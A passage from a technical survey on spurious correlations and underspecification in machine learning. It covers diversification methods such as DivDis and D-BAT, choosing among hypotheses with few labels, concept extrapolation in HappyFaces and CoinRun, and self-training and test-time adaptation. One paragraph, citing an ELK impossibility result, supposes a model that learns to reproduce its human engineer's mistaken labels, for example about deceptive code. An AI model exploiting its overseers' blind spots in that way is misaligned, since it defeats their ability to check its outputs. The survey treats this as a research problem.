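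Both methods do worst when the ratio is near 1, which happens when a developer collects inputs from a source where exceptions are rare. Suppose one photograph in a hundred shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and the rest look like the training data. The animal and background rules agree on 99% of the photographs, so their mutual information is 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69. DivDis would penalise this pair of rules almost as heavily as two identical ones. The developer has to supply a collection with many more exceptions, which requires knowing something about the spurious feature.

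Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of the ratio, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio. Either way, the developer needs at least a few correct labels to estimate the ratio, because it is defined by comparing the spurious rule's labels with the correct ones.

The unlabelled set can also introduce a new shortcut. Suppose the unlabelled photographs all have a date stamp from the camera. The second model could classify by the background when there is no stamp and reverse its answer when there is one. It would fit the training data and disagree with the first model on every unlabelled photograph, without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails whenever telling the two data sets apart is easier than learning another feature. Large networks find such shortcuts more readily, so they needed a smaller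 weight on disagreement, α. Across the experiments, the best α ranged from 1 down to one millionth.

### Why disagreement alone is not enough

Even with ideal unlabelled data, all of the hypotheses may be wrong. A flexible network can fit the training labels and still give the new inputs any labels. With two classes and n new inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible labellings, most of which follow no sensible rule.

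Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n new inputs, there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses that all fit the training data, with every pair agreeing on at most half of the new inputs and none of them right on more than half. For example, if the correct labels for four new inputs are 1111, seven hypotheses could label them 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110. Any two of these differ on at least two inputs, so they count as diverse, yet none gets more than two labels right. The proof extends this pattern to larger sets with the Hadamard code, a standard error-correcting code.

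In practice, the hypotheses that networks find are far from random. The same group measured this by training pairs of networks on a hypothesis's labels and checking how often the two agreed on new images. Agreement was 63% for random labellings of CIFAR-10 images, 83% for the correct rule, and 82% and 81% for the hypotheses from D-BAT and DivDis. But those hypotheses were right on only 60.1% and 57.3% of balanced two-class test images. Networks without pretraining had found alternatives to the spurious rule that other networks could learn consistently, but these alternatives were mostly wrong too.

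The alternatives a network finds depend on its architecture and pretraining. The next table shows selected results on two benchmarks, with each network pretrained on ImageNet unless noted. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracies on the version without counterexamples. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects, and its figures are average accuracies on real photographs after training on clip art and product pictures. The D-BAT figures are for its second model, and the DivDis figures are for its better head.

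| Network | Waterbirds: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Transformer, pretrained with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
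| Transformer, pretrained without labels (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |

The second-best network scores between 10 and about 20 points lower than the best. The best network also differs between benchmarks, so a good choice for one task may fail on another. ImageNet accuracy is not a reliable way to choose a network either, because the MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet accuracy of all the networks tested but was not the best on every benchmark.

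On Office-Home, the choice of network affected accuracy far more than diversification did. The transformer pretrained with labels reached 75.9% with ordinary training, well above any ResNet-50 result with either method. DivDis lowered accuracy with four of the five networks in the table. The benchmark was not built to contain a perfect spurious feature, so training the heads to disagree may have replaced a good rule with a worse one.

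DivDis's 70.5% on Waterbirds is also below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported with the same type of network. The later study used a different release of the data and switched off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies in training. A 12-point gap from such details suggests that developers should not expect to match the published figure on their own data.

Adding more heads to DivDis did not compensate for a poor choice of network. With the MoCo-v2 network on Waterbirds, it scored 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five. Performance dropped further with many heads, up to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging the disagreement over all pairs of heads makes the loss hard to minimise.

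Extra heads have helped on data built to contain several useful features. Lee and colleagues tested collages of four small pictures (a digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle), each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1% and on clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. The best accuracy on vehicles was still 53.4%, barely above chance.

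The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a training set in which two artificial rules agreed with the correct one. A simple fully connected network tended to learn one artificial rule and a ResNet-18 the other. Benoit and colleagues then ran D-BAT with two unlabelled sets. In each, one artificial rule was always wrong and the other was right half the time.

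| Rule that is always wrong on the unlabelled set | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one the fully connected network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one ResNet-18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT worked when the first model's mistake had a spurious ratio of 0, as the theory predicts. The training data were identical in all four cases, so a developer could not have used them to choose between the networks.

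### Disagreeing about features

A different approach makes models rely on different parts of the input. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, compare the models' input gradients, which show how each model's output would respond to a small change in every pixel. For models f₁ and f₂, the penalty at a training image is

cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂) = (∇f₁ · ∇f₂)² / (|∇f₁|² |∇f₂|²).

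The penalty is zero when the two models' gradients are perpendicular, and small changes to an image that affect one model then tend not to affect the other. The penalty uses training images, but unlike a reward for giving different labels, it doesn't conflict with labelling those images correctly.

An image has so many pixels that models can satisfy this penalty trivially. For example, two models can both recognize the digit in a collage but use different pixels of it. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which discourages sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. They learned which changes are natural from unlabelled images, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images.

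On the collages, they trained eight models and took the best one for each of the four pictures. With the first penalty alone, the average accuracy was 63.0%, hardly better than the 62.5% from ordinary training, and training 1,024 models with that penalty raised it only to 71.9%. With both penalties, eight models reached 76.2%. Training each model further on the pixels it used most raised this to 84.8%, close to the 85.5% reached by models trained directly on the test distributions. However, the unlabelled images included the test collages, with all combinations of pictures, so this approach too benefited from inputs that break the spurious correlation.

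Gradient penalties may work less well on larger images. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, an earlier version of the gradient-penalty method that lacked the second penalty learned only the digits, while DivDis still learned something about house numbers and clothing.

### Later uses of the idea

Some successors use disagreement to detect new inputs. In *Diversify and Conquer* (2025), each head trains on its own guesses for unlabelled data and so develops its own bias. Such bias is normally a fault of training on self-made labels, but here it helps the heads disagree, and a mutual-information loss keeps their biases distinct. The method treats an input on which the heads disagree as an outlier, which probably belongs to none of the known classes.

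*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) needs no separate unlabelled set, which makes its method easier to apply. In each training batch, it blurs each image with a probability of 30%. The heads learn the correct labels of the clean images and learn to disagree on the blurred ones. However, a blurred cow on grass is still a cow on grass, so blurring doesn't create the new combinations of animal and background that would separate a rule based on the animal from one based on the background. The method is also designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, not to choose better labels for them.

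Some work applies diversification to a classifier already in use. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to unlabelled new inputs, usually by making its predictions more confident, which lowers their entropy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one such method with five random seeds on heavily blurred ImageNet photographs. The final entropy was nearly the same each time, from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%. Low entropy is therefore another goal that many hypotheses meet equally well, so it can't be used to choose between them.

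Their remedy adapts several copies of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its features, and keeps the rest fixed. The method penalises similarity between the copies, for instance in their input gradients, and averages their predictions. It improved on existing methods by 1 to 4 percentage points. Much of this gain may come from averaging alone, since with a transformer that adapted to one image at a time, several copies without any penalty already beat the best earlier method by 2.23 points. Averaging also avoids having to pick one copy, but it forgoes the larger gains from picking the right copy when the others are wrong.

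A related problem for language models is that a request can have several reasonable readings. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on short Python tasks whose descriptions left out necessary details. Repeated answers were 2.79 times as inconsistent for these tasks as for tasks with complete descriptions. Yet for 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten sampled programs behaved identically. In those cases, sampling one model repeatedly did not reveal that another reading existed.

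## Choosing among the competing hypotheses

Disambiguation uses extra information to pick one of several hypotheses that fit the training data. For example, labelling one desert cow as "cow" is enough to rule out the background classifier, and the animal classifier can then label the other desert cows. Labelling a cow on grass would not help choose between them, because both classifiers give it the same label.

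### Which inputs to ask about

The main procedure that Lee and colleagues use is active querying. It starts from the heads that DivDis has trained to fit the old labels and disagree on new inputs:

1. For each unlabelled new input x, add up the differences between the heads' predictions, Σ_{i≠j} |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|.
2. Ask a person to label the m inputs with the largest totals.
3. Keep the head that gets the most of these labels right.

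With two classes and many heads, the total is largest when the heads are evenly divided. If eight heads are certain of their labels, a 4–4 split has 16 disagreeing pairs and a 7–1 split has seven. Inputs that split the heads evenly are useful to label because either label counts against half of the heads. But the procedure picks all m inputs at once, and they may all divide the heads in the same way, in which case the extra labels add little.

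Asking one question at a time avoids this redundancy. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a greedy method that looks for the label that would eliminate the most wrong rules, checks it, removes the rules it contradicts and repeats. By the paper's rough estimates, random labelling increases the number of labels needed by a factor equal to the ratio of all examples to those on which the rules disagree. If they disagree on 2% of examples, random labelling needs 50 times as many labels. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) uses a similar loop to choose among candidate programs. The method finds a condition on the input under which many candidates behave differently, asks the user a multiple-choice question about the right behaviour, and repeats until all remaining candidates behave identically.

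Random querying is simpler. A person labels a random sample of the new inputs, which can happen before anyone has trained the heads. Lee and colleagues prove that it picks the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is

m = 2 ln(2N / δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. For two heads, δ = 0.05 and a difference of 50 percentage points, 36 labels are enough. With 64 heads it takes 63, so extra heads cost little. A small difference costs far more, since two heads 5 points apart need about 3,500 labels. In that case a wrong choice also does less harm.

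A person can sometimes choose without labelling any new inputs. Grad-CAM, a visualisation method, highlights the regions of an image that most affect a head's output. On the digit-and-vehicle images, one DivDis head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the task was about vehicles could pick the right head by looking at the highlighted regions of a single training image. Existing outlines of the objects in a data set could automate the comparison. The method works only if the features are in different places, so it would not separate a rule based on an object's colour from one based on its shape.

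### How few labels can be enough

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two other methods, giving each the same number of labelled new images, from 4 to 128. The first method added images that contradict the spurious feature to the ordinary training set. The second trained a classifier in the ordinary way and then retrained its last layer on a set balanced across groups. On the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA whose training sets had no images that contradict the spurious feature, DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128.

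DivDis also trained on a large set of unlabelled new images, which the two other methods did not use, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing queries well. DivDis used labels more efficiently even with random querying. Once training has produced a few distinct rules, labels are needed only to choose between them.

On the digit-and-vehicle images, active querying found the better head with one label, while random querying found it with 32. But using labels only to choose a head cannot improve that head. With a hundred more labels, the choice would have been the same, whereas retraining on them could have improved the head.

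### HappyFaces and the intended task

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept or goal learned in one setting to a setting where the features that defined it no longer occur together. The company Aligned AI built HappyFaces, an image benchmark for concept extrapolation. Every labelled training image shows either a smiling face with the word "HAPPY" written across it or an unsmiling face with the word "SAD". The unlabelled images also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY".

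The training set doesn't show whether the developer wanted to classify facial expressions or read the words on the images, so the algorithm must produce a classifier for each task. A person can then label a smiling face marked "SAD" to show which task was intended. That label also determines the correct labels for the other images on which expression and word conflict.

The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on their own tasks, measured on equal numbers of images from all four combinations of word and expression. Two classifiers that both read the word would score 100% on words and 50% on expressions, an average of 75%, so only results above 75% show that the algorithm has separated the features. Methods that need few conflicting images do better on this benchmark. Aligned AI reported 92.5% when only 10% of the unlabelled images were conflicting, a spurious ratio of 0.9,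 which is far from the balanced data that suit DivDis.

The unlabelled data also determine which rival rules an algorithm considers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes images with one handwritten digit above another. In training, both digits are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of either digit also predicts the label. Unlabelled images with a 0 above a 1 distinguish the top digit from the bottom one as features. Images that join the left half of one digit to the right half of another would distinguish different features.

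### CoinRun and one human choice

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied concept extrapolation to an agent that plays the platform game of that name. The agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right end, so "reach the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. In the test levels the coin was in a random place.

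ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) first learned from game images which situations had brought a reward in training. It then collected images from 50 new levels, without reward information, and produced two candidate reward functions. One gave a high score for reaching the right-hand end of the level and the other for reaching the coin. A person could choose between them by comparing an image that scored highly under one with an image that scored highly under the other. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

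| Agent | Test levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent runs into the coin by accident. The standard agent did only 3.63 points better, probably because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. ACE's best result, a gain of 16.20 points over always moving right, depended on the human choice, which supplied one bit of information. Without that choice, the gain was 9.92 points.

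Unlike the standard agent, the final ACE agent practised in the new levels. The practice was small compared with the 200 million steps of original training, but giving the standard agent the same practice would have made the comparison fairer. Armstrong and colleagues also called ACE proprietary and did not explain how it finds the two candidates, so outsiders could not reproduce the result from the paper. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later described a method with the same name.

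An agent can also ask for help whenever it is unsure, without forming rival hypotheses. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, with an agent trained on the new levels as the helper. Help always improved performance, but agents that asked when their confidence was low mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than asking based on any of the five confidence measures, and about as well as using a novelty detector.

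The agent's features apparently did not represent the coin. To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained two help-seeking rules directly on the new levels. The rule given the game images requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given only the agent's features requested help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. ACE used the images, where the coin is visible, which may be why it could find a reward function based on the coin.

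### When nobody can answer in time

If a system has to act before a person can reply, it can average the hypotheses, choose the action whose worst case is least bad, or abstain.

Averaging worked in CoinRun because the two goals are compatible. An agent can collect the coin and then continue to the right. But labels usually exclude each other. If one head assigns 99% probability to "cow" and another assigns 99% to "camel", their average is 50% for each, which doesn't help choose a label.

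Averaging can also make the agent ignore one of its goals. Suppose one action scores 10 under one reward function and 0 under the other, while a compromise scores 4 under both. The averages are 5 and 4, so the agent picks the first action, which does nothing for the second goal. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the values instead, so that each extra point counts for less. With ln(1 + score), the first action gets 2.40 and the compromise 3.22. But he calls such combinations "more a placeholder than a full method", and they fail when the goals are opposed. If one reward function is the negative of the other, every action averages zero, so the agent can't use the average to choose between them.

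For a classifier, the cautious action is often to abstain. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 10, abstaining has a loss of 3, and a correct label has no loss. If two equally likely hypotheses disagree about an input, either label has an expected loss of 5 and a worst-case loss of 10, so a classifier that minimises either quantity abstains. If earlier answers have made one hypothesis 80% likely, its label has an expected loss of 2, and a classifier that minimises expected loss issues it. A classifier that minimises worst-case loss still abstains until it has excluded the other hypothesis. The worst-case rule can be applied without probabilities, but it labels fewer inputs.

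However, abstaining is suitable only when waiting is safe. A doctor can usually look at a scan that the classifier left unlabelled the next day, but stopping a car in a fast lane to wait for an answer is dangerous.

### Spending a larger labelling budget

New inputs often mix familiar examples, shifted versions of known classes and new classes. Labelling a familiar image adds little information, but labelling a shifted image can improve the classifier, and labelling an image from a new class can improve the novelty detector. *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) studies which images to send to a person who can answer with a known class or "none of these".

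The images with the highest novelty scores may come mostly from new classes, so AHA looks for the score at which images from new classes become as common as images from known ones. It uses half the labelling budget to find this point with a binary search that tolerates noisy answers, and the other half to label images just above and below it. It then retrains the classifier and the detector on the old and new labels.

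In one test, 30% of the unlabelled images were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, 40% were noisy versions of CIFAR-10 classes and 30% were textures. The table shows the results of labelling 500 images, using the energy score to measure novelty. The usual threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Images labelled | Familiar / noisy / texture | Accuracy on noisy images | Textures accepted as familiar |
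|---|---|---|---|
| Highest novelty scores | 0 / 87 / 413 | 85.44% | 8.47% |
| Nearest the usual threshold | 67 / 263 / 170 | 87.55% | 9.50% |
| AHA | 17 / 219 / 264 | 88.80% | 4.69% |

By contrast, Bai, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* that with 100 labels, choosing the highest-scoring images gave 86.62% accuracy on noisy images, compared with 85.12% for choosing images near the usual threshold. They measured each new image's novelty from the gradient of the classifier's loss, using the classifier's own prediction as the label. They subtracted the average training gradient from each new gradient, found the direction in which these differences were largest overall, and scored each image by the square of its difference's component in that direction.

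The mix of images probably explains much of the difference. In the 2025 test, only 10% of the unlabelled images were textures, but the 100 highest-scoring images were 57 noisy images and 43 textures. That is close to the balance AHA searches for. Of the 100 images near the usual threshold, only six were textures, so the detector had few to train on. The two tests also used different scores, so the mix may not be the only cause.

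Having labels matters more for accuracy than carefully choosing which images to label. In the 2025 experiments, ordinary training without labels for new images was 75.05% accurate on noisy images. Labelling 1,000 randomly chosen images raised this to 89.22%, and choosing them by gradient score raised it to 90.31%. The choice of images made a bigger difference to novelty detection, where the model accepted 9.45% of textures as familiar with random selection and 4.91% with the gradient score. Choosing by energy score was slightly worse than random on both measures.

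Adding labels also has diminishing returns. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 500 cut the share of accepted textures from 22.16% to 7.50%, while increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000 cut the share only from 4.91% to 3.60%.

People can also help by resetting a detector's threshold. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, point out that a threshold chosen to accept 95% of familiar inputs can let through 60% to 96% of new ones. Their method uses human feedback to limit the share of new inputs accepted.

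### When the answer does not settle the matter

Choosing the best hypothesis helps little if all of them are poor. With two classes and two heads, exactly one head is right on each input where they disagree. If a person labels 16 such inputs and the better head gets only nine right, probably neither head has learned the intended rule.

Active querying requests labels only for inputs on which the heads disagree, so it can miss a worse problem, where the heads agree on a wrong label. If both heads give the same wrong label to 10% of the new inputs, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of those inputs. It therefore makes sense to use part of the labelling budget on random inputs, even though they are less efficient for choosing between heads.

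Coding models that settle on one reading of an incomplete task description have the same problem. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* reports that they often miss the intended reading, and that on one benchmark taking more samples did not solve this. Training may help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewarded agents for asking a person useful questions, and they then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on either database queries or software engineering tasks alone also improved their questions on the other.

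The person may also give a wrong answer. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a choice based on one label fails 10% of the time. The majority of five labels fails less than 1% of the time, if one head is right on all five inputs.

More labels from a person do not help if one of the hypotheses has learned to reproduce that person's errors. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model trained on labels that are always correct. The model could learn to give either the correct label or the label its human engineer would give, since both rules fit the training data. The rules differ only where the engineer would be mistaken, for example about code written to deceive. If the developer asks the engineer to label such code, the answer will always favour the wrong rule. Choosing correctly requires evidence that does not depend on the engineer's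 judgement, such as the results of running the code in a safe environment.

Even a correct label rules out only the classifiers that contradict it. Labelling one desert cow rules out the background classifier, but the remaining classifier might use the animal's whole shape or only its horns. If all the cows in the unlabelled set have horns and none of the camels do, nothing will prompt the developer to ask which feature it uses. When a hornless cow arrives, the two possibilities can give different answers, and the developer needs new hypotheses and another label.

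## Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Choosing among hypotheses takes at least a few correct labels for new inputs. Self-training does without them by treating the classifier's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled new inputs.
3. Keep the labels whose confidence is above a threshold.
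4. Retrain the classifier on those labels, often together with the original examples.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Retraining a classifier on its own labels may not change how it labels inputs. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) point out in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that a classifier already fits every label it has just produced. It can lower its loss further by becoming more confident, without changing any labels. Learning a different rule requires something else, such as a limit on the size of the classifier's weights or a penalty for labelling an image and a slightly altered copy differently.

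### Sixty wrong labels

Suppose a cow-camel classifier labels 1,000 new photographs, 400 of the labels pass the confidence threshold, and 85% of those are correct. The next round of training then uses 340 correct labels and 60 wrong ones.

The next round can correct the 60 wrong labels if they are scattered. Suppose they belong to blurred photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and each photograph resembles many others with correct labels. If training penalises different labels for similar photographs, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives those 60 photographs the correct labels.

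Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove a version of this. They call two images neighbours if slight alterations of each can produce the same image. Their main assumption, expansion, is that any small set of images from one class has a neighbourhood at least c times as large as the set. If c is above 3 and fewer than a third of the images in each class have wrong pseudo-labels, the classifier that best balances fitting the pseudo-labels against consistency satisfies

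error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · (pseudo-label error) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ,

where μ bounds the share of images whose correct label a slight alteration could change. With c = 6 and μ = 0, an error rate of 15% falls to at most 6%, or 24 of the 400 labels. The theorem also caps c at 1/a, where a is the largest share of wrong labels in any class. If the classes are equal in size and all 60 errors are cows, a is 30%, c is at most 3.33, and the bound is only 12.9%, or about 51 labels.

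Now suppose the 60 are all cows in the desert, which the classifier labelled "camel" because of the sand. The background rule fits all 400 pseudo-labels, while the animal rule contradicts 60 of them, so retraining favours the background rule. The neighbours of a desert cow are mostly other desert cows with the same wrong label, so a consistency penalty spreads the error. If another 100 desert cows that were just below the threshold now pass it, 160 of 500 labels are wrong, or 32%. A higher threshold would not remove these errors, because the classifier is confident in them.

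### Minimising entropy during use

Most test-time adaptation also learns from the classifier's own predictions. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a widely copied method that minimises the average entropy of the predictions for a batch of B inputs:

L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_c p_c(x_i) ln p_c(x_i).

Here p_c(x_i) is the probability the classifier gives to class c for input x_i. Like pseudo-labelling, minimising entropy reinforces what the classifier already predicts. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that the two methods are equivalent for a linear two-class model when this loss is replaced by a close approximation and pseudo-labelling relabels the inputs after every training step.

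Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. These layers subtract each feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation, multiply the result by a scale γ and add a shift β. Tent recomputes the means and standard deviations from the current batch and uses gradient descent to adjust γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

On corrupted ImageNet photographs, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the means and standard deviations alone. It also cut the error of a house-number classifier on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0%. But it raised the error of a handwritten-digit classifier on house numbers from 71.3% to 79.8%.

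Much of the benefit can come from recomputing the statistics, which involves no self-made labels. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested methods on 15 kinds of image corruption, each at five strengths, in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. Tent raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, and recomputing the statistics alone raised it by 12.2. Each method harmed accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild corruptions on which the original classifier was already at least 90% accurate.

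*ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving any label: enlarging all the logits and shifting them all towards one class. Doubling logits of 2 and 1, for example, raises the top probability from 73% to 88% but leaves the label unchanged.

The second shortcut can make a classifier give every input the same label. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, traced this collapse to a skew that exists before adaptation starts:

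| New inputs | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet in heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The network in the first two rows had trained on hospital 2. At hospital 5, the shift had moved more than half of the tumour patches to the "normal" side of the classifier's fixed boundary. Minimising entropy then moved them further from the boundary and moved other patches to the "normal" side too. The collapsed classifier is very confident, so a developer couldn't detect the failure from its confidence, but one who knew roughly how common tumours are would notice that they had disappeared from its labels.

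To prevent collapse, Nielen and colleagues divide each input's loss by the product of the number of classes and the share of inputs that get the same predicted label. At hospital 5, this initially gives a weight of 0.59 to patches labelled normal and 3.33 to patches labelled tumour. They report that the method worked on their medical data sets. It is less clear that each predicted class should have equal influence when one class really is rare.

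### Conditions under which self-training helps

Self-training works better when the inputs change gradually. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell gender from American school portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years and 75% on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised accuracy on them to 77%, while self-training on portraits from the intervening years in order raised it to 84%. Without regularisation, the gradual method also reached only 77%.

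After a small change, most inputs are still on the correct side of the boundary, so most pseudo-labels are right, but errors can build up over repeated steps. In Kumar and colleagues' bound, each step multiplies the loss by up to 2/(1 − r), where r is the distance an input can move in one step divided by the margin the classifier keeps around its boundary. With r = 0.25, the factor is 2.67. They also construct a case in which the loss grows exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. The inputs themselves have to change gradually. Mixing a growing share of the final population into the old one did not help in their experiments.

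Self-training can sometimes remove a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. Chen and colleagues prove that entropy minimisation reduces the feature's weight to almost zero in a linear classifier when the feature is independent of the label among the new inputs. The proof assumes that the classes are well separated, and that the starting classifier is fairly accurate on the new inputs and does not rely too much on the feature.

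Their simplified loss, exp(−|s|), shows why. Here s is the classifier's score, and its sign gives the label. Suppose the animal contributes 3 towards the right label, and the background adds or subtracts 2 equally often. The scores are then 5 and 1, and the average loss is 0.19. Ignoring the background would make every score 3 and lower the loss to 0.05, so training reduces the background's weight.

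If the animal contributes only 1, the scores are 3 and −1, and half of the labels are wrong. Ignoring the background would make every label right, but it would also raise the average loss from 0.21 to 0.37, so training keeps the classifier using the background. If the classifier ignores the animal, entropy minimisation gives the background even more weight.

Self-training also had mixed results on coloured digits. When colour matched the digit's label in 95% of training images, self-training on randomly coloured digits raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When it matched in 97%, the starting classifier relied more on colour and was only 72% accurate, and self-training lowered this to 67%. In a test with celebrity photographs, where hair colour perfectly predicted gender in training, self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. In all of these tests, the unlabelled inputs broke the spurious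 correlation, which diversification also requires.

### The Camelyon17 comparison

Tumour detection at a new hospital was an early large test of these methods. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues measured all the results below in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), except the DivDis result, which Lee and colleagues added in 2022.

| Method | Accuracy at the test hospital |
|---|---|
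| Pseudo-Label | 67.7% |
| Ordinary training, no image alterations | 70.8% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% |
| CORAL | 77.9% |
| Ordinary training with image alterations | 82.0% |
| NoisyStudent | 86.7% |
| DivDis | 90.4% |
| SwAV | 91.4% |

Pseudo-Label and FixMatch both relabel each batch during training. FixMatch also trains the classifier to give a heavily altered image the label it gave a lightly altered version of the same image. NoisyStudent finishes training a "teacher" on the labelled data, then trains a "student" on the teacher's labels before relabelling. CORAL makes the features of old and new images statistically similar. SwAV pretrains on the unlabelled images without pseudo-labels.

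Lee and colleagues left SwAV and both kinds of ordinary training out of their comparison. When these were included, Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and CORAL all did worse than ordinary training with the same image alterations, and DivDis was not the best method. DivDis and SwAV differed by one point, which is less than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about two points for each method).

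DivDis probably also used labels from a new hospital. By default, Lee and colleagues choose between two heads using 16 actively queried labels. They mention no exception for Camelyon17, although their list of settings omits this data set. If they followed the default, DivDis used labels from the new hospital to reach 90.4%, and its 3.7-point lead over NoisyStudent cannot be credited to diversification alone.

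The other methods also used such labels. Sagawa and colleagues used labelled images from a separate validation hospital to tune every method and decide when to stop training. DivDis took its unlabelled images from that validation hospital, so its 16 labels presumably came from there too. The other methods had unlabelled images from the test hospital, which should have been an advantage. Because the comparison is uneven in both directions, it cannot rank the methods precisely.

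Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch did much worse than NoisyStudent because it relabels frequently, so its early labels come from a half-trained classifier. On satellite images, NoisyStudent raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 37.8%, while training on the true labels of the unlabelled images gave 58.7%, so better pseudo-labels would clearly help.

Pseudo-labels can be used more cautiously to choose among finished models. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) used them to decide which saved version of a Camelyon17 network to keep. In the first run, choosing by pseudo-labels gave the same version as choosing by true labels from the new hospital would have.

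### Long streams

Short tests can miss collapse. *RDumb* (2023) introduced much longer streams of images whose corruptions keep changing. EATA, a relative of Tent that adapts only to confident and varied inputs, improved a vision transformer on an older benchmark, but on the long streams the transformer did worse with EATA than with no adaptation. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) may have seen no collapse because their longest test had only 256 batches.

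The remedy in *RDumb* is to restore the original weights at fixed intervals. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) tested this on nine streams of one million images each. Average accuracy was 16.8% without adaptation and 41.6% with adaptation and a reset every 1,000 steps. Resetting only when the entropy of the predictions moved more than 2.5 standard deviations from its recent average raised accuracy to 44.2%. Moving the weights only part of the way back gave 41.7%. Adaptation was very useful on these streams, as long as resets regularly removed what the classifier had learned from its own labels.

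### Language models that grade themselves

A language model can produce its own training signal by majority vote over its own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) has the model answer each question several times, takes the most common answer as the pseudo-label, and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that match it.

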